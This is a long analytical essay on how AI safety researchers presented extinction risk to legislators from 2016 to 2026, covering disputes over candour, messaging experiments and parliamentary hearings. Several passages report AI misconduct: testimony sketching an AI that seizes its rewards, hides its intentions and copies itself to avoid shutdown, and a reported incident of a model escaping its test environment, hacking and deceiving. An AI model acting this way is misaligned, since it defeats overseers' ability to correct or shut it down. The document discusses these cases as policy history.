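Similar wording in a submission and an official report is weaker evidence of influence than any of this. Officials and submitters may have read the same paper, as both sides in Washington had read "Concrete Problems". Several people may have asked for the same thing, as they did for the Commission on AI. Officials may also have received the same advice more than once. In the UK's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the minister told the peers that the AI Council's Roadmap "echoed" their message, so either body could have claimed credit if the government had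 acted on it.

The order of events can also rule out influence. Ord and colleagues asked the UK in June 2021 to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the American commissioners had recommended human control of nuclear decisions three months earlier. The similarity much more likely comes from an old idea that specialists in both countries shared.

The timing supports a connection between the researchers' request and the National AI Strategy but does not establish one. The request came three months before the strategy, and both the subject and the wording are unusual for a government. But the White House had already recommended monitoring AI milestones in 2016, and the strategy's drafters may have known about AGI from many other people. An account from one of them would be stronger evidence than any comparison of texts, and successive drafts would also help. The EU expert group published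 a draft, so readers can see how its paragraph on long-term concerns changed, but not which member asked for the changes.

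## The dispute among those involved: credibility, dilution and candour

AI safety researchers disagree about whether it was wise, or even honest, to adapt the argument for officials. The harshest critics wrote in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made politicians readier to discuss AI, and they mostly criticised what their colleagues were doing at that time. Anything their criticism implies about 2016 is hindsight. Statements from before 2023 are milder, but they are better evidence of what people thought while they were writing to governments.

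### Common ground between the two camps

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 6 October 2016 that nobody had to choose between long-term and short-term threats from AI, since some actions would address both (Baum 2016). A White House report six days later made a much stronger claim, that almost exactly the same policies were right whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. Baum's claim could hold even if superintelligence also called for other policies.

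In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the camps "presentists" and "futurists". Many futurists care about the distant future because far more people may live then than are alive today. Presentists want to work on systems that exist, and distrust predictions that nobody can test. Some resent any mention of long-term AI because the field has been through cycles of hype and disappointment. Baum cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

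Baum wanted both camps to unite against the attitude that AI is worth developing for its own sake, whatever it does to society. They could encourage AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, do safety research that applies to any AI, and build expertise in government. Researchers and officials were more interested in near-term AI, so he thought emphasising it would often help. Researchers who got used to considering present harms would probably keep the habit as AI became more powerful, and some would go on to think about future generations. Officials who had dealt with present systems would be better prepared for later ones.

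Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) similarly argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to see privacy and algorithmic bias as disconnected from the risk of broad superhuman capabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, also objected to the labels. "Long-term" can mean that a system is advanced, or that its effects are far off, uncertain or extreme, and a concern can have one of these features without the others. Each feature is also a matter of degree, so the labels draw attention away from systems far more capable than today's but far short of superintelligence.

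In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. One official might want records of AI incidents because she is worried about biased hiring software, and another because she expects AGI.

Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and Maas all contributed to evidence for governments, so their articles partly defended their own practice. When the Cambridge researchers asked Brussels for incident records without mentioning extinction, they were doing what several of them had recommended in print. That makes it hard to accuse them of deceiving their colleagues, though the officials who received the advice may never have read the articles.

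Evidence from the time also suggests that talking plainly about superintelligence damaged people's credibility. In June 2015, Soares, who had just become head of MIRI, said in a question session on an effective altruism forum that journals had rejected a number of its papers because of their "weird AI motivation". In a second session in October 2016, he said that several AI researchers, some of them prominent, had told him they had largely agreed with the safety concerns for some time but had felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently (MIRI, 2016). He thought that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which uses a cleaning robot as its main example, perhaps marked the turning point. His remarks are the best contemporary evidence for the credibility argument, although they are one man's impression and concern scientists, not officials.

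### Testing the overlap on two policies

A policy serves both camps if even an official who thought superintelligence impossible would choose it. Suppose a measure costs C a year and prevents near-term harm worth B a year. Let L be the loss from a superintelligence disaster, and p the yearly probability that the measure averts one. The measure is worth adopting if B + pL is greater than C. If B alone exceeds C, it is worth adopting whatever the value of p, so the two camps agree. Otherwise, the answer depends on p.

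If a £20 million programme of robustness research helped AI systems cope with unfamiliar conditions, and so prevented £50 million of failures in hospitals and vehicles, both the near-term and long-term camps should fund it. Baum's own example of work that both camps could support was "Concrete Problems". He reported that Dario Amodei, one of its lead authors, told an interviewer in August 2016 that the problems applied to near-term and long-term AI alike, and that people from both camps had praised the paper.

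The camps agree more about the direction of spending than about the amount. An official who gives superintelligence no chance should stop when another £1 million of research prevents less than £1 million in losses from failures, while one who fears it should keep spending. The two officials may also choose different problems. In 2016, developers of ordinary products had little reason to study how to detect a treacherous turn, which matters a great deal to anyone who fears superintelligence.

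The camps disagree about limits on building the most capable systems. In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) says it wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. Suppose, using invented figures, that a halt costs £10 billion a year in delayed benefits and prevents £1 billion of near-term harm. An official who puts the probability of a superintelligence disaster at zero should refuse. One who values the loss from such a disaster at £100 trillion should accept if its probability is above about one in 11,000. Whenever the near-term benefits of a halt are smaller than its cost, the decision depends on how likely a superintelligence disaster is, and no argument about present systems can settle that.

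Baum's list of shared policies contains nothing of this kind. He suggested government posts for AI experts, lasting institutions to govern AI, and laws general enough to still apply as the technology changes. He was looking for common ground and had no reason to include divisive policies, so his list can't show how much it leaves out.

As a fallback, MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide to. An official who doubted superintelligence might still want that power over a project that helped people make weapons, but would probably give up less to get it.

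Before 2023 safety researchers asked officials for few limits on general AI, so most of their requests served both camps. The overlap argument is a good defence of those requests but a weaker defence of leaving out the larger danger, because the size of that danger affects how much an official should spend and how soon.

### The accusation of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) wrote *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* after discussing a pause in AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They report that too many people thought stopping progress towards AGI would be best but was not feasible, and that asking for it would make officials take their feasible proposals less seriously. These people concluded that they should be tactical while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false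 things" is lying, whatever the motive.

When Leahy and Alfour called for a halt, people repeatedly told them that most of the safety community disagreed. They believed that many of its members privately agreed with them, and that their silence made a common opinion look like a fringe one. They argued that anyone who kept quiet to seem reasonable made it harder for others to speak. Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They complained that industry leaders had used such policies to portray a moratorium as extreme.

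One commenter objected that hiding a belief may mislead others but is not what most people call a lie. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another reader found this pedantic and wanted people to discuss the substance. The first commenter replied that loaded definitions make it harder for a community to find the truth.

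The wage example works because a legislator who hears a demand for $15 can easily guess that some campaigners would like more. An official who read about a cleaning robot in 2016 would have found it harder to guess that the person describing it feared human extinction. However, Bostrom had explained that fear in a book, which he cited in his response to the White House.

Leahy and Alfour were describing the arguments of 2023. They wanted people to say publicly that progress towards AGI should stop, and there is little evidence that the witnesses of 2016 believed it should. Their definition is still useful for the earlier period because it focuses on what a reader would conclude from a text.

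### Soares's case for courage

Soares made a related accusation in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), that many people who understand the danger are too cowardly when they talk about it, especially in Washington. By cowardice he means what they say, not their tone. His standard example is a person who fears superintelligence but talks about AI-assisted bioweapons because that subject seems more acceptable.

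Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them said only that future AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might wipe people out through a process that could start in as little as three years. Soares later dated the dinner to late 2024. He names nobody, so outsiders cannot check the story, but in his account the guests softened their message for a listener who was already more alarmed than they sounded.

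Soares also cites as evidence the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. Soares concedes that the evidence is partly filtered. Most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book in private.

One instructive disagreement concerns SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for regulation strong enough to prevent it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been so mild that politicians took it for an attempt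 to burden a normal industry. He asks why people who really expected everyone to die would request annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. Soares replied that he recalled thinking an explicit bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said this memory might be hindsight bias.

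They also disagreed about why the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming extreme, had moved. The commenter attributed the shift almost entirely to improvements in AI. Soares gave more credit to people who had spoken bluntly to members of Congress, and to demonstrations in which AI systems cheated or avoided shutdown. If improvements in AI were the main cause, the same bluntness might have achieved little in 2016. In 2024, MIRI itself named the release of ChatGPT as a cause of the shift, which partly supports the commenter.

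All of Soares's evidence dates from 2023 or later. He began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and says in the essay that he has been urging candour for "a few years". A footnote includes his friend's caveat that courage working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023. The caveat applies even more strongly to 2016. In the few cases of plain speech from that period, officials neither punished the speaker nor did much about the warning. The Lords joked with Bostrom in 2014 and moved on to jobs, and the Commons committee cited Price's submission on superintelligence for its statement that nobody had built general AI.

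His 2016 response to the White House advised against broad regulation and did not mention extinction. Nine years later he criticised others for similar choices, in an essay that doesn't discuss the change.

Some objections concern honesty as much as tactics. One commenter, who put the risk at around 25% where others put it above 90%, said that he could not honestly announce that the race "should stop" without knowing what kind of stop would follow. He compared this with Iranian leftists who campaigned against the Shah but could not control what replaced him. A second commenter replied that many people in this position would stop the race if they could do it well, but end up telling outsiders only that stopping is naive. This seems right, because an official who hears only that objection may not realise that the speaker finds the present situation unacceptable.

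Another contributor distinguished confidence from what he called "frank futuristicness", since a speaker can be hesitant about a startling claim or confident about a dull one. His example of too little frankness was a call to regulate AI companies on the grounds that vaccine makers face stricter rules, with no explanation of how AI might threaten humanity. Several submissions to Brussels fit that description, although they were answering questions about product safety.

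### Near-term language as cover

Critics who doubt the whole superintelligence argument fear instead that talk of present harms may win trust and money for a speculative agenda that officials would otherwise reject.

The best-known criticism from AI ethics is that warnings about superintelligence are a distraction. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that "hand-wringing" about an existential threat drew attention away from real problems with AI. Her main example was discrimination built into software that classifies people, including software used to assess criminals. She noted that the warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. Baum quotes the passage as typical of the presentist camp. Crawford accused people of talking about superintelligence too much, so her argument is not evidence that they hid it, but it does explain why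 an AI ethics scholar might resent them for adopting her subjects.

A critic who thinks bias and product safety were a cover for long-term concerns would do better to quote Baum himself. He recommended emphasising near-term issues partly because some of the people they attracted might later come to care about the long term. The critic could add that the Cambridge researchers sometimes introduced themselves to regulators without mentioning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

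Baum published his reasoning in an academic journal, where the people he hoped to persuade could read it, and he argued that the near-term work was worth doing anyway. The researchers' requests support his argument, because audits and incident records help people harmed by present systems even if the person requesting them is thinking about AGI. The accusation would be much stronger if the researchers had neglected the near-term problems once they had officials' attention, or had asked for money for one purpose and spent it on the other. The submissions and reports discussed so far don't show them doing either.

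In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a former organiser describes campaigners using near-term concerns in this way, though in a later period and for a different audience. The organiser spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, and had expected people who joined for any reason to come round to the extinction argument, as people who become vegan for the environment often come round to the moral case. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI and had "literally" no response. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now thinks the threat of extinction should be central to everything the group does.

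This shows that some campaigners did hope to lead people from present concerns to worrying about extinction. It is weak evidence about officials, who, unlike members of a Facebook group, have to respond to a consultation. Others still believe in the approach. One commenter, who came to the subject through a 2023 public letter on extinction, recommended starting with jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, because people can see those problems now.

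A critic made a more precise accusation in the comments on a fundraising appeal from MIRI (2025). The critic accused a MIRI employee of a "motte-and-bailey" argument, in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. According to the critic, the employee was defending the modest claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, when MIRI's actual position was that building it would very probably kill everyone. The employee denied that the two claims conflicted. MIRI was not hiding the extreme claim, since it had just published a book with that claim in the title. The criticism fits the 2016 submissions better, because their readers often saw only the modest claim. Bostrom's warning to the White House of "serious risks to human society" is much easier to defend than the argument in his book.

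### How much did they have to hide?

All these accusations assume that the researchers had firm views to hide, which the record from the time only partly supports. When a questioner asked Soares in June 2015 when AI would arrive, he gave a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 80 years and added, "That is to say, I don't know." He was speaking to potential donors and sympathisers, and a short timeline might have helped his case with them. In the 2016 session, his colleague Jessica Taylor agreed with a funder's estimate that there was more than a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. Officials who received vague dates from such people were probably getting their real opinions.

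The researchers could be unsure when AI would arrive and still have strong opinions about what would happen next. In the same 2015 session, Soares said that the default path led "almost entirely" to unfriendly AI, MIRI's term then for AI with goals that conflict with human interests. He fairly strongly expected AI to improve quickly after it reached human level. Asked for the probability that humanity or a good successor would survive the next 1,000 years, he answered, "Not great." His uncertainty about timing explains why he gave OSTP no date, but not why he didn't tell it what outcome he expected.

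The evidence suggests that MIRI's staff believed what they told the government about policy. In 2015 Soares saw two routes to a good outcome, either researchers building an aligned AI powerful enough to prevent others from building dangerous ones, or a very large amount of international coordination. He thought the first looked slightly more promising, but he supported work on the second and called it badly neglected. In October 2016 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, told supporters that a law requiring everyone to build AGI in a certain way did not seem feasible. He expected the leading AI teams to adopt good safety methods voluntarily, because "AI scientists tend to be reasonable people".

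According to MIRI's 2024 update, the institute had until recently put much more hope in technical solutions than in an international agreement. By 2020 its leaders had judged that a research effort begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in a poll in autumn 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. The institute then made policy and public communication its priorities, and its 2024 communications strategy says it wants to "shatter" the Overton window. The 2024 account is hindsight, but it matches what Soares and Bourgon had said years earlier. It is therefore unfair to treat Soares's 2016 advice against regulation as an example of the cowardice he criticised in 2025.

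### Omission, emphasis and false impression

People on different sides of the dispute often use "hiding" for three different things. Omission is leaving out something the author believes and the reader would want to know. Emphasis is mentioning it but giving most of the space to something else. A false impression arises when a careful reader comes to believe something the author thinks is untrue, and the author could have foreseen this. Omissions don't always mislead, and a text can create a false impression even if every sentence in it is true. Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying covers false impressions. The commenter's defence of a $15 minimum wage is a defence of omission.

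Soares's response to the White House is a good test because he had answered questions on the same subjects thirteen months earlier for an audience that already took the risk seriously.

| Subject | June 2015, to effective altruists | July 2016, to the White House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | 5 to 80 years; "I don't know" | Widespread disagreement among experts | Same view |
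| Speed of improvement | Probably fast | Harm could occur "on digital timescales" | Omission |
| Outcome by default | "Almost entirely" unfriendly AI | "Foreseeable safety and control difficulties" | Omission; possible false impression |
| Race between developers | "Pretty bad" | A warning near the end that haste leads people to cut corners | Emphasis on research |
| Government's role | Coordination neglected, technical work slightly more promising | Research and cooperation; no broad regulation | Largely the same view |

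MIRI's response is the serious case. In it, Soares wrote that it was hard to be confident about AI's long-term effects, and he told officials that researchers' worries "bear little relation to the doomsday scenarios" of Hollywood films. The second statement is accurate about how the harm would happen, but an official could easily take it to mean that he did not expect a doomsday of any kind. Together, the two statements suggest that Soares was moderately worried, but he had told effective altruists that things would go badly by default.

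He had innocent reasons to leave this out. OSTP had asked for brief answers about safety and control, not for personal probabilities. He was writing for an institute whose researchers did not all share his opinions, and his 2015 answers were already public under his own name. It would therefore be too strong to say that he concealed his view. Still, an official who read only the response would have underestimated how worried he was, and he could probably have foreseen that.

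He could have corrected the impression within the word limit by adding one sentence saying, for example, that some researchers at MIRI expected disaster unless people solved these problems first. He would not have had to change the research he requested or his advice against regulation.

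## Experiments and later testimony as tests of the dispute

The closest substitutes for rerunning the White House's 2016 consultation with a blunter response from Soares are experiments that vary how a message describes AI risk, and hearings at which the same people testified before and after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

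In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint of Crawford and others that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

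One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines on average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

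| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
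| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and there is no consistent sign that they became less worried about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 in May fits the distraction theory, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

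*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what institutions fund, regulate and put on their agendas. A committee with two hours for witnesses has to choose between topics even if each member can worry about both. Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask participants to judge a speaker, so their experiments can't show whether a witness loses credibility by mentioning extinction. Concern about that loss was the usual reason for toning the argument down.

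### Testing messages on legislators and voters

The best experiment on officials, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, randomly varying the content. Some legislators received a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing rivalry with China. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails invited legislators to a webinar, and the researchers counted who clicked, registered or attended.

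Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control emails, and expert information did no better. Legislators of both parties responded equally to economic and ethical framings, and those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage. A researcher in 2016 who explained the risk with a cleaning robot instead of a theorem therefore probably chose sensibly. But neither framing concerned superintelligence, so the experiment doesn't show how much mentioning it would have reduced engagement. Clicks also measure interest rather than agreement. According to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the emails went to legislative offices, so staff may have made some of the clicks.

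Messages about extinction do badly with voters when tested against messages on other subjects. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least persuasive in each set. The aim was to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

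This method ranks messages against one another, so last place doesn't show that a message puts people off. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower the theme's score considerably, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously and want public pressure for regulation, which they recommend building by talking about jobs and children.

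In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested a version of this near-term hook on voters. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with regulation. The consultants expected the present problems to make the catastrophic risks more credible.

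In the first round, the script supported the catastrophic claims with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the consultants replaced these warnings with an incident at the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. They report a "sizable persuasive effect". They had also begun to admit that the risk sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films and *Star Trek* episodes.

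If Engagious is right, a present problem makes listeners worry about loss of control only if it is a small example of the same failure. A model escaping a test fits that description better than biased hiring software or job losses, which are different kinds of problem. Witnesses in 2016 had no such incident to cite, and Bostrom's list of famous names in his White House response resembles the script that failed with conservatives. The evidence is thin because Engagious publishes no scores and changed several parts of the script at once. Participants also supported its six proposed policies, including incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they feared catastrophe, as Baum would have expected.

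Voters in a focus group are a poor substitute for a select committee. Committee members read submissions, hear witnesses contradict one another, and have to defend their conclusions to colleagues and journalists. They may follow an unfamiliar argument more easily than voters, but they also have more to lose by appearing gullible.

### Osborne in 2016 and 2023

Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine learning researcher who had estimated how many jobs computers could take over, gave evidence to the Commons inquiry on 28 June 2016, five weeks after Cotton-Barratt. He was not then a public advocate of the superintelligence argument, so his case is better evidence of a changing field and audience than of adaptation.

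The transcript from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee begins with Nicola Blackwood's standard question about how close intelligent general-purpose machines were. Osborne called them "a very distant prospect", and most of the later questions concerned jobs. Tania Mathias then asked how anyone could verify that a system able to plan and learn was still working as intended, which she called "the Hollywood question". Osborne disagreed, saying that it was a critical, unsolved research problem and that deep learning, the technique behind many recent successes, was especially hard to verify. When she asked about aligning machines with human values, he said the difficulty was knowing what those values were. The MPs did not hear what might happen if the control problem stayed unsolved.

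Osborne testified again on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The transcript, the Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), opens with the chair, Greg Clark, reading out three questions that ChatGPT had written for the inquiry. Osborne appeared with Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral student, and their written evidence had used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk". Graham Stringer, who had apologised for his *Terminator* question in 2016, asked Osborne without apology whether people should be frightened of AI. Osborne predicted rapid change but did not say whether people should be frightened.

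Cohen was more direct. Tracey Crouch asked him about the risks to users and to people who encounter AI in everyday life, and he answered that superhuman AI posed a different class of risk, namely that "it could kill everyone". He explained why with an analogy:

- A dog that wants treats will do what its trainer rewards, until it finds the cupboard where the treats are.
- A bear in the woods would simply take the bag by force.
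- Developers train AI with rewards too, so a system powerful enough to seize control of its own rewards would have a reason to do so. It would then spend all the energy it could get on keeping that control, and leave none for people.

Neither Bostrom, before the Lords in 2014, nor Cotton-Barratt, before MPs in 2016, had given this reason for an AI to resist correction. Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, asked why people could not just pull the plug. Cohen replied that a much cleverer system would avoid raising suspicion while people could still shut it down, and might copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. In effect, he was describing the treacherous turn. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and returned to the question of how to check the output of present systems.

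Aaron Bell asked whether the fear of AI was like the old fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen said academics had examined both fears closely and only the one about AI had survived. Osborne then told Bell that the "bleak scenario" was realistic, and that AI could threaten people as people had threatened the dodo. He wanted governments to prevent an arms race and "play for as much time as we can". Cohen proposed rules only for systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, which would not affect most AI. He thought there was a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and a chance that it would take more than 60.

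Osborne's tone had changed more than his estimate of timing. In 2023 he still thought AI was "very far" from human level, and said that far more capable systems might come this century but not immediately, which is compatible with "a very distant prospect". The claim of harm was new, and he confirmed it only after Cohen had raised it and Bell had asked him directly. In 2016 the MPs had mainly asked Osborne which jobs would go, but in 2023 they asked him and Cohen what superhuman AI was and whether catastrophe was likely.

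### Bostrom in 2023

Bostrom gave evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 October 2023, eight days before the UK's international summit on AI safety (*Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy*, 2023). Bob Seely MP began by asking him, "Does humanity have a future with AI?", and then mentioned Skynet. Bostrom replied that increasingly powerful general AI would bring "existential risks to the survival of the human species". He described the alignment problem, the danger that people would misuse systems they could control, and the unpredictable results of many systems interacting. He had not made these points about losing control of AI to the Lords in 2017.

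Bostrom still gave only part of his argument, without using the word "superintelligence" or explaining why a misaligned system would resist correction. When Seely asked about AI in control of nuclear weapons, Bostrom said that this would be dangerous but that the bulk of the risk lay elsewhere, because policymakers could see that danger for themselves. Seely then suggested state surveillance and asked whether he was missing the point. Bostrom called surveillance "definitely one aspect" but never told the committee where the bulk of the risk lay, and the conversation moved on to political advertising.

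Bostrom's requests had become firmer since 2016, when he called regulation based on concerns about advanced AI premature. He now wanted developers to test new language models before release to ensure they would not help people produce biological weapons or commit cybercrime. He also proposed a statement that AI should benefit all humanity, an idea he had raised with the Lords in 2017. Soares later used AI-assisted bioweapons as his example of a subject people raise to avoid discussing extinction, but Bostrom had named extinction before bioweapons, which he offered as a point on which rival states could agree.

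At the same hearing, Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, objected that talk of existential risk was a distraction. She said that big technology companies fostered it and that it could lead people to overlook bias, data theft and disinformation. Bostrom had answered the question he was asked, as he had when Giddens asked about his book in 2014. The hearing is therefore weak evidence that he had become bolder, though it is better evidence that MPs had become bolder.

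### Plain warnings since 2024

ChatGPT did not by itself persuade officials to take existential risk seriously. In May 2024, eighteen months after its release, senators led by Chuck Schumer published a road map for AI legislation. The road map and its associated material mentioned existential risks only once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also called fears for human existence exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

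The campaign group ControlAI then tried blunt language systematically. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez and her colleagues asked British lawmakers to support a statement whose first sentence says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the world to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI". Staffers and MPs who saw it beforehand said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and over 100 lawmakers supported the campaign.

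This is the clearest case of a wrong prediction about officials' squeamishness. The evidence is limited, because the figures come from the campaign and lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more interested than those who don't. A hundred supporters is also a small share of the more than 1,500 members of the UK's legislatures. The statement asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so signing it did not commit anyone to a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest, and that support spread faster after 40 or 50, once lawmakers saw colleagues on the list.

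Her method was also less blunt than the statement. She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because a campaigner lacks the authority to make that claim convincingly. She instead shows lawmakers the names of the signatories of a 2023 warning about extinction, then explains why they were concerned. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and about 80 to 85% of the lawmakers she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI. Many of them had therefore not already become alarmed by using it.

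Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist whose work the White House's research plan had cited in 2016, did not soften his view when he gave evidence by video to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Sir Desmond Swayne MP held up the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he had been sent, and asked how concerned the witnesses were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven." Asked about building a bunker, he said that bunkers would not help and that the only chance was not to build superintelligence.

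Yampolskiy thought that AI would probably match human workers at any computer-based job between 2027 and 2030, and asked the committee to recommend a ban on uncontrolled general superintelligence. The other witness, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, put his concern at "a four or a five" but told members they should still listen to "the 11s". Baroness Lawrence called Yampolskiy's account of uncontrollable systems "scary stuff". The chair, Lord Alton, called the session "a wake-up call" and saw a parallel with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Metcalfe had called the scenario unrealistic three years earlier, but nobody did so at this session.

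In January 2026 peers raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one specifically about an international moratorium. According to García Martínez, they repeatedly asked ministers about the government's plans, including whether it would consider a prohibition. In the 2018 Lords debate, Rees had mentioned the subject only briefly. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea of ControlAI claims that the group's work led to two Lords debates and to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Anthony Aguirre of FLI testified. García Martínez gives some credit to outside causes, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI.

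Lawmakers have been quicker to speak about superintelligence than to legislate on it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by ControlAI, but bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that eleven MPs, including Swayne, also signed an amendment that would create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk.

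### Why the later evidence cannot settle the dispute

Advocates of candour can say that officials tolerated the word "extinction" in 2025 and might have done so in 2016 if more people had used it. Defenders of caution can say that officials tolerated it only because AI had improved and careful researchers had made the subject respectable. Both accounts predict the warm reception that Yampolskiy and ControlAI received.

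The audience had changed. Clark could open a hearing with questions a machine had written, and García Martínez could point to experiments in which AI systems schemed against their instructions. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Comparisons of this kind can show how opinions shifted, but not how officials in 2016 would have treated a warning they never received.

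Earlier caution may also have made later candour possible. García Martínez relies on the 2023 statement, and Dario Amodei is one of the signatories she points out to lawmakers. He was a lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Soares thought might have made it easier for researchers to admit their concerns. If it did, campaigners who now speak plainly benefit from credibility that milder language helped build. But the signatories may instead have become concerned because of Bostrom's book, which was not mild, or the systems they were building.

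Researchers could test part of the question. Following Schiff and Schiff, they could email thousands of legislators the same request for safety research, adding to half of the emails one sentence saying that some experts expect disaster without it. They could then compare how many offices in each group replied, agreed to a meeting or supported the request. This would measure how the sentence that Soares left out affects responses today, among legislators who have used ChatGPT and may have read about AI systems escaping their tests.
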